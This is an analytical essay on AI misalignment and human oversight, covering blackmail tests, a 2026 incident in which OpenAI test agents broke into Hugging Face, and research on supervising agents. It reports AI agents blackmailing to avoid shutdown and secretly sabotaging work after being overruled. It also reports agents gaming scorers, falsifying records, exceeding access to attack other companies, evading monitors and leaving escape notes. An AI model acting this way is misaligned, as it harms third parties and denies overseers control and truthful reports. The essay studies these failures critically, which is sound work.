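Emergent misalignment starts with someone training a model on bad examples. In 2025, Anthropic ran separate experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, testing 16 models from across the industry without first training them on such examples. It gave them roles as agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model read internal emails suggesting that it would soon be shut down, and others revealing that an executive was having an affair. In one run it threatened to expose him, The Jerusalem Post reports, although nobody had asked it to blackmail anyone.

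Anthropic then added instructions such as "Do not jeopardize human safety" and a ban on using people's private affairs as leverage. According to The Decoder, these rules reduced the harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that AI does what people tell it to do, because some models did what they had been told not to do.

Instructions still mattered a great deal. In *From 8B to Frontier*, outside researchers reran the blackmail scenario on 22 models and classified about 7,000 responses. They had earlier found that a small model, Ministral 8B, used blackmail in 18% of runs, and in 68% when its standing instructions were more permissive. The higher rate is comparable to those of the most advanced models. So people can strongly influence a model through its instructions, but a business that worded them loosely could unintentionally make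 blackmail almost four times as likely.

Critics object that the set-up was contrived, and Anthropic largely agrees. In a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, it explains that it deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. The models generally used ethical options when they had them, and they mostly behaved safely when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic knew of no case of such harmful behavior in real use at the time, but a year later Lynch and colleagues cited an agent that had published an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code.

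The objection is a good reason not to read the blackmail rates as forecasts, since an office agent will rarely discover an affair and plans for its own shutdown in the same inbox. But tests of rare situations can still be informative, as car crash tests are. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often when it said it believed the situation was real, which is some evidence that the models weren't just playing along with an obvious test. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's statements about its beliefs may be inaccurate.

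Anthropic has since attributed the behaviour largely to training text, including fiction in which AI systems deceive people and resist shutdown. Kaplan says that people fear AI because they have seen too many films. He may be right, but the models were trained on the same stories. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on situations very like the test cut the blackmail rate but didn't improve the models' behaviour in a separate assessment. Teaching them the reasons for good behaviour worked better, and so did training them on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the original evaluation.

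That is a success, but only on that evaluation. In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in simulations with newer models. In one simulation, an agent objected to an experiment at an AI laboratory and its managers overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly undermined the experiment in about half of its 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never undermined it secretly, but many interfered without permission and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after October 2025, interfered openly in more than half of its runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they searched for scenarios that would make particular models fail.

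Another of their simulations shows why instructions alone don't determine what happens. The founder of a fictional company asked an agent to help him mislead investors about a payment to himself. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went along with most of what he asked. In another, it began by helping but then secretly warned the investors, even after he had told it to stop. The founder's instructions can't explain why the agent did harm by obeying in one run and disobeyed to prevent harm in the other.

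### When nobody intended the result

The claim that AI systems do only what people tell them to do is false, because nobody in these experiments told the models to blackmail an executive, and Anthropic had told some of them not to. The human-direction claim is true if it means only that people caused every result. They wrote the villain stories, picked the coding examples, designed the office scenarios and rewarded the models.

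People can still be responsible for harm they didn't intend an AI system to cause. Kaplan's comparison with toys fits, because a manufacturer can be responsible for a choking hazard it never intended. If responsibility required intent, everyone involved might escape blame. A reader of the Persuasion essay described how this could happen in a state or an army, where the engineers say they only built the system, the officials say they relied on technical advice, and the operators say they followed orders. Holding the maker accountable for a defect doesn't require finding someone who wanted the harm. It should also get easier as research accumulates. A company could fairly have been surprised by emergent misalignment in 2024, but it has much less excuse now.

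However, preventing accidents requires different precautions from preventing crimes. To prevent misuse, a company can check who its customers are and refuse dangerous requests. Those checks don't catch a fault that appears when an honest customer makes an innocent request. The company has to search for that fault in places that have no obvious connection with what it changed. Toy makers have an easier task because they know roughly what a child can do with a toy and can recall it after the first accident. The developers of a capable agent know much less about what it might do, and the first accident may be a large one.

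Betley and colleagues found their effect only because someone happened to ask a model trained on code about other subjects, which a company in a hurry might not have done.

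## What did the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show about human control?

The 2026 break-ins showed that AI agents sometimes knowingly do what people have told them not to do, and that the people in charge can miss it for weeks. In the best-documented case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, on the weekend of 11 July. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and the company didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

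Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers events from April to July. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

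OpenAI could limit what the investigators saw by removing confidential details, though they say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators searched them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI wanted to know how good two of its models were at hacking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was an internal research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to persist with hard problems and work with other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model.

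The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret code, called a flag. Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that staff intended to seal off from the other agents and the internet.

Staff had switched off several safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking in OpenAI's products. They also lacked the products' standing instructions, which encourage agents to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later found that restoring the product instructions and software could cut agents' chance of breaking into other systems during the test by more than 99%. It calls these experiments preliminary,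 and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. But if the figure is even roughly right, training alone had not restrained these models enough, and they depended heavily on the safeguards that staff had removed.

ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible by the intended route, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

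### From a message board to Hugging Face

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found it could leave messages for other agents in a service that all the sandboxes shared. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, set up mailboxes and vetoed one another's plans.

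The agents quickly worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags, because they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify cheaters. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, no such check existed, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the supposed check worked so they could fool it.

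Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines, and they downloaded private data and four private code repositories.

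OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the message board. The investigation doesn't show what the others would have done if they had found it. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in.

Bostrom and Omohundro expected capable agents to protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their goals were. The attack fits the prediction about resources better than the one about survival. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour classified 66 as broadly interested in getting shared infrastructure or credentials, although the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. But agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help the rest. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Bostrom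 could reply that survival is only a means to an end, and that an agent with a hopeless task gains little by carrying on.

### What the agents wrote about permission

In many passages of the transcripts, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it."

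There were a few exceptions. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the other agents for their consent to email a researcher and request access to some data, then dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would manipulate a real person.

Almost none of the agents considered telling a human. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent raised the possibility, and none of those agents tried it. One found exposed credentials and wrote that reporting them wasn't its task. Others saw no obvious way to reach a person and didn't look for one, or they reported the problem to the other agents on the message board instead.

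A model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acts, and the investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for awareness of the rules. But the agents' behaviour also suggests that they knew they were breaking the rules, because they put great effort into hiding their cheating from the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, all of them small trials that the investigators could easily spot. The agents often wrote about getting past automated checks but rarely about deceiving people.

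OpenAI traced much of this behaviour to training. It once asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it exactly, and earned a reward. Later reviews showed that this kind of cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool, and believes they carried the habit over to channels it had never approved. Carlsmith described this gap between reward and intention, and here it led to an attack on another company.

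### The warnings before the attack

More than a month before the attack, some OpenAI staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The table lists what people or monitoring systems at the company detected and what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access during training | The activity continued |
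| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared service, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
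| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to evidence of the attack | Staff stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It had locked out the remaining agents by 13 July and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about agents breaking into more of its own infrastructure, and staff found the connection to the Hugging Face attack while investigating that.

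Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that some early signals could have prompted a faster response and that leaders of its incident response didn't grasp the significance of the messages between agents. Their failure to do so in June is partly excusable, because people expect to see hacking during a hacking test and can easily dismiss an alert about it.

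The excuse is much weaker by 5 July, when staff found that someone had taken control of a service the whole research environment relied on, which no task had called for. Staff fixed the specific weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later, and agents were on the internet again within a day. Keeping the tests off until someone understood what the agents had been doing would almost certainly have prevented the attack that weekend. This precaution was foreseeable, and OpenAI would have lost little by waiting, since nobody needed the results soon for a model it didn't plan to release. The managers who launched *Challenger* had a similar choice and would also have lost little by delaying.

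Removing the tasks that no model had ever solved would also have helped, and the test's creators had warned that many were impossible. But removing them probably wouldn't have been enough. The first message in May came from an agent whose training task depended on a missing file, and OpenAI says it can't guarantee that every problem in a large training run is solvable.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

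Many experts thought the press was wrong to describe the agents as rebels, as it often did in July. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* quotes several examples of this coverage, including an Associated Press joke that the director of *The Terminator* had warned everyone.

In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She thinks the word "rogue" benefits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models sound powerful. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik also blames the people in charge. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) objects to a podcaster calling the agents a civilisation, which she thinks draws attention away from human failures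 at OpenAI.

How people describe the break-ins can affect what governments do. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden, argues in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* that calling an agent reckless is a category error. People who think the agent made a bad choice will mainly want research on better-behaved models, while those who think the company tested it carelessly will want compulsory testing, duties to report incidents, and liability for foreseeable harm.

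OpenAI's timeline is the best evidence for this reading, and OpenAI had the most to lose by publishing it. Khlaaf overstates one point when she says basic engineering could have "perfectly prevented" the attack. The agents exploited several software flaws that nobody knew about, so fixing every known flaw would not have stopped them. Halting the tests would have prevented the attack, though, and stronger isolation might have too.

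Some critics go further and claim that the agents simply did what people told them to do. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American, though he added that it did so by cheating. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* calls the episode obedience, not rebellion, because the agents never stopped pursuing a goal people had given them. Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents had not been cheating or hacking but following a logical path that nobody had properly closed off.

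This goes too far, because the instructions said that only one route to the flag counted, and an obedient agent with an impossible task would have reported that it couldn't do it. These agents instead pursued a passing score by means they had acknowledged were outside the task. The poor restrictions that Higgins points to don't show that the agents weren't cheating, since agents can cheat even when nobody has restricted them properly. Social Europe also proposes a test of real agency, based on whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. As the essay mentions, a few of the agents did refuse to take part in the attack. Their refusals may have reflected only safety training, but if that rules them out, it is hard to see how anyone could apply the test.

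People who find the incident alarming mostly accept that OpenAI made mistakes, but they worry about how far the agents went without anyone directing them. Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and suggesting that it might be the last. Yoshua Bengio wrote on LinkedIn that controlled tests had for months shown models cheating and deceiving, and that this was a real case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) defends the word "rogue" because the agents got into another company's network without any human knowing or approving.

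The investigators' strongest evidence is that the agents achieved things together that they probably couldn't have achieved alone. Hundreds of them kept a project going for days, handed off work when a run was about to end, and learned from one another's failures. Nobody had designed this way of working together. It is hard to attribute this cooperation to a fault in the sandbox, because a more secure sandbox would have contained the agents without changing what they tried to do.

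Khlaaf explains why nothing stopped the agents, while Cotra and her colleagues address a separate question, what the agents did when nothing stopped them. The word "rogue" is misleading if it means rebellious or malicious, but accurate if it means acting without permission. A company that uses it in the second sense is still to blame. OpenAI remains responsible for what its agents did, but it plainly wasn't controlling them, and human direction is a safeguard only if people can control the agents.

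The way OpenAI set up the outside inquiry gives some support to Khlaaf's suspicion of the company. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. Outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour in great detail, but the public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI for what its staff did between May and July.

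### A normal accident?

A third reading puts less weight on either the agents or the staff. After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will occasionally fail even if competent people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways the operators can't foresee or even see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

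Much of the Hugging Face incident fits this description. A set of faulty tasks, a very persistent model, a service shared between sandboxes and credentials that strangers had left online would each have done little harm alone. One precaution made the system more complex, because OpenAI supplied software through the shared service partly to reduce the sandboxes' direct contact with the internet, and the agents turned that service into a message board. The coupling was also tight, since the agents went from a single Hugging Face server to administrator-level access over a weekend. OpenAI's own explanation, "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", is much like Perrow's description of such accidents.

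However, Perrow's theory explains that weekend better than the six weeks before it. In a tightly coupled system people have no time to correct a fault, but OpenAI had from late May until July to correct this one. The combination wasn't rare either. Agents set up message boards in May and June, and when agents built another within two days of staff wiping the system in July, OpenAI could no longer reasonably call it unexpected.

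The theory is still useful for judging the remedies. Perrow distrusted added safety devices because each one gives a complex system another part that can fail or mislead its operators. Much of OpenAI's plan involves such additions, such as more monitoring, alerts and layers of network control. The company has also simplified the system by removing the shared service from its test environment and cutting off most outbound connections. It could also start fewer agents at once, which would give people more time to notice a problem before hundreds of agents were working on it.

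### Break-ins at other organisations

OpenAI wasn't the only organisation to lose track of its agents. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, Moody (2026) describes two other major incidents that became public that summer. Like Khlaaf, Moody dislikes the word "rogue".

The first also involved OpenAI. In May its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. Some posted under a name that looked identical to a site administrator's. Blocking the agents' access to the site would have prevented this, though few people would have thought to do so in May. OpenAI's decision afterwards mattered more. Moody writes that the company seems to have known about the wiki for months without disclosing it. If it had treated the takeover as a serious incident at the time, staff in June and July would have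 better understood what the messages between agents meant.

The second happened at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. During its security tests, agents invented human identities and used them for social engineering, manipulating people into giving help or access. Agents can't manipulate people they can't contact, so the decision that mattered was how much contact with the outside world to allow. The institute exists to look for dangerous behaviour, so it could have foreseen this risk. It also has no AI product to sell, so it is hard to dismiss every report of this kind as advertising.

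Anthropic disclosed three break-ins about a week after OpenAI's announcement. According to Elmira's *When AI Escapes*, agents left a secure test environment and got into the systems of three companies without authorisation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that staff had set the tests up incorrectly, and that the cases went back to April. A routine check before each test that the environment was really closed could have prevented the break-ins, so this case supports Khlaaf's reading more directly than the Hugging Face attack does.

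Meta has had similar events, according to PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour. With so many organisations involved, carelessness at one company is no longer a good explanation. Perhaps they all neglected the same basic precautions, as Khlaaf's argument would suggest. But they employ some of the people who know most about the danger, so sealing off a capable agent may be harder than it looks.

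### Did the agents want to do harm or avoid shutdown?

Neither of the two main reports describes an agent with a lasting aim to hurt people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent he had tracked "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. The agents were looking for information about a scorer. When they found little of use at Hugging Face, the leading coordinator on the message board stopped assigning work on the attack.

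Although the agents got into outside systems, they didn't copy themselves to other computers either. The models kept running on OpenAI's machines, where staff could turn them off. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them. The reports don't describe any agent trying to prevent this, and some agents that later lost their access just noted the loss or waited for access to return.

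This is only weak evidence that such agents would accept being shut down, because nobody at OpenAI was knowingly trying to stop the attack while it was going on. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should address that question and could take months.

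One press report suggests that an agent had something closer to an aim of escaping. Three people told Reuters that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's restrictions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that Reuters couldn't establish any link with the Hugging Face attack. The sources were anonymous, and neither main report describes these notes, so the claim needs confirmation before anyone relies heavily on it.

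OpenAI's report shows that stopping agents is harder than switching off one machine. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the shared service. Staff then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 23 July, staff reported shutting down everything running on the research model and related models, but six days later they found another version still in use.

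## Can people supervise systems that are faster and more capable than they are?

OpenAI's staff could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but for more than a week nobody there knew about the attack. Human oversight requires people to monitor an AI system as well as be able to approve, override or stop what it does. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people supervise machines, and in 2026 several teams published studies of people supervising AI agents. The results are mostly discouraging, but they also suggest where human attention helps most.

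### What an overseer needs

Suppose an AI agent asks an engineer for permission to delete some old files. She needs to know which files it would delete, and to understand enough to see that one of them is the only copy of a customer database. She also needs time to check, the authority to refuse, and the willingness to refuse while the rest of her team waits.

A supervisor's approval protects nobody unless she has the relevant information, understands it, has the authority to refuse, and is willing to use it. OpenAI's staff lacked information in mid-July, but in June they had received an alert and misunderstood it. A clerk who may overrule a computer but has to justify it to a manager every time may have authority only on paper. People become less willing to refuse because nearly every request is harmless, so a refusal usually turns out to have wasted everyone's time.

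A company can give an engineer authority over an AI agent in her job description, but it's harder to give her the understanding and time she needs to supervise it. As agents get faster, she has less time to check each action. As they become more capable, she understands less of their work because she couldn't have done it herself.

### Accepting a machine's wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine when it is wrong. People may follow its bad advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Complacency is the related habit of checking a machine less closely the longer it works well.

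Governments often rely on human oversight anyway. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, proposals and other documents on how officials should oversee algorithms, such as those that help decide which families to investigate for child neglect. Green concluded that the great majority of research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

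People can trust algorithms too much, but they are also bad at telling which advice to reject, so the freedom to reject it may not improve their decisions. American judges regularly override algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. There are exceptions, and Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

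### Why better AI makes people less useful as checkers

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of people working with AI, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it covers an earlier generation of systems. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

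Combinations of people and AI did much better than people alone. But on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small. The losses came in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combinations slightly outperformed the better of the two, although there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance.

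How skilled people were compared with the AI mattered more. One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. When identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored only 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

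If that pattern holds, human checkers start to make results worse at about the point when AI overtakes them, which is when people most want a safeguard. But these experiments measured average accuracy, not the ability to prevent a catastrophe. An overseer who made many routine decisions slightly worse would still be worth having if she could recognise and stop the one action in a million that would do terrible damage.

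### How people check the work of AI agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which 36 people who knew some Python used an AI coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. In one, the program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

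Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes, or 39%. When they missed one, they usually didn't suspect it, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the compulsory check, but often they just reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to review its own work. In five cases a participant ran a test that exposed the mistake but didn't realise what the result meant.

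Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the mistakes and beginners fixed 17%, which fits the finding that skilled people are better at checking. The share fixed also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did, though practice may explain some of the improvement. The exercises were short, with planted mistakes and little at stake, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% is not a general rate. The misplaced confidence is still worrying because people who feel sure have no reason to ask for help.

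An agent can also do harm that doesn't show up in the code it writes, such as by deleting data or reading passwords. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. Those who reviewed code carefully were therefore only slightly more careful about actions.

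Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, and approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake. Still, 63% of them found at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding, so telling them to try harder is unlikely to work.

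Reviewers may also relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 30% in the earlier half of their reviews to 37% in the later half, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the agents' code in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause. But reviewers mostly comment on faults, so they would also comment less if the agents' code had improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly.

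The most direct test comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. At some point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when testers had already answered 50 or more requests.

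The testers were working on somebody else's project, so they had little reason to care what happened to it, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing their approval with an automatic check. Real users approve 97% of approval requests, but most of those requests are probably safe. The decline during the session is more informative than the 13.6%, because it fits the older research on complacency. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

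### Ten thousand actions an hour

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour. The 1,200 or so agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board in July would have reached that rate with about eight actions each per hour. A reviewer who judges one action a minute sees 60 an hour, or 0.6% of the total, so the company would need 167 reviewers to check everything. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous and a single reviewer picks actions at random, she will see a dangerous one about once every 17 hours.

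The company could use an automatic filter that sends her only suspicious actions. She can review 60 an hour, so if the filter finds 9 of the 10 dangerous actions, it can send her at most 51 harmless ones. This means it has to clear about 99.5% of the 9,990 harmless actions correctly. If it cleared only 98%, it would send her about 200 false alarms an hour along with the 9 dangerous actions. She would have time to review fewer than a third of them, and would see two or three of the dangerous ones.

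Even with the better filter, she still has to recognise the dangerous actions it sends her. If she refused dangerous requests only as often as Anthropic's testers did, she would stop about one of the nine. She would probably do better, because 15% of what she sees would now be dangerous, which would give her reason to stay alert. But a filter that blocked everything it flagged would stop all nine, though it would also block 51 harmless actions.

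Ordinary engineering controls can reduce the number of actions people have to review by making some actions impossible and others reversible. But too many actions remain for people to judge one at a time, so any company running agents on this scale has to let software make most of the decisions.

### Using AI to supervise AI

Since August 2026, a second AI system has normally checked the actions of Anthropic's coding agent for many of its users. This system, called a classifier, examines each action before the agent takes it and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. People see a request for approval only in some cases. In one session inside the company, a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the classifier detected a mismatch when the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control.

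The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company had shown its testers, and it didn't get worse as sessions went on. The trial suggests that keeping a person as a second line of defence might add little. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those, so adding their refusals would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people, who refused about 5% of them, compared with 15% of the ones it caught.

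These results come from Anthropic's study of its own product, and the announcement gives no matching figure for harmless commands that the classifier blocked by mistake. Apollo Research, an outside company, attacked the classifier with invented examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, but it still missed 7% of the examples. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

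An AI checker doesn't get bored, and it can keep up with any number of agents if the company pays for enough copies. But someone has to check the AI checker too, because if it resembles the system it monitors, both may have the same blind spot or unintended goal. People can look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning. That reasoning may not reflect how the models actually reached their decisions, but Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had helped the company catch its own research agents cheating.

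People can also test a checker by planting dangerous actions and counting how many it stops. This uses scarce human attention much better than approving requests does, because finding a flaw in the checker improves every later decision it makes. But the tests can include only dangers that their designers know how to recognise, and a system more capable than the designers might do harm in ways they wouldn't recognise.

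With an AI checker, people are in charge in the sense that they write the rules and an AI system applies them, rather than a person deciding what each agent may do. A bank's directors control its lending in a similar way, without approving every loan. The directors have real control as long as they can find out whether the staff follow the rules. If people can only find out by asking another AI system, their control depends on that system being reliable, and human oversight was needed because AI systems might not be reliable.

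### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to make human oversight compulsory. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions, policing and critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

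The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee an AI system be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14* lists their other powers: to disregard or reverse the output, to intervene, and to stop the system.

None of this applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

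The article deals fairly well with information, understanding and authority, but it sets no minimum time for a decision. It tries to counter automation bias by making overseers aware of it, which may not be enough. An overseer who knows about the bias but must answer a request every ten seconds will still approve nearly everything. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew about incidents with agents were less careful, although knowing about incidents differs from knowing about one's own bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

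Regulators may also struggle to enforce the requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but that doesn't show whether anyone would press it in time. Article 14 would also do little about agents that break out during a laboratory's own tests, as OpenAI's did, because it concerns systems in use.

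### Who takes the blame?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" to rule out arrangements in which a person merely presses a button whenever a computer prompts them. The idea has spread to civilian law. Seven of the documents Green reviewed call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest that overseers must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green objects that most officials in high-stakes jobs are already free to disagree, and that this freedom hasn't improved their decisions.

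The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a broader definition of meaningful human control in 2018. A system meets it if the system responds to the reasons that matter to people, and if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for the results. That person needn't approve each action, so the definition allows AI to supervise AI. But the requirement to understand the system is hard to meet for the most capable models, because nobody fully understands what they can do.

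People who are nominally in control of a system may be blamed for its failures even when they had little real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but automation was part of the reason they were unprepared.

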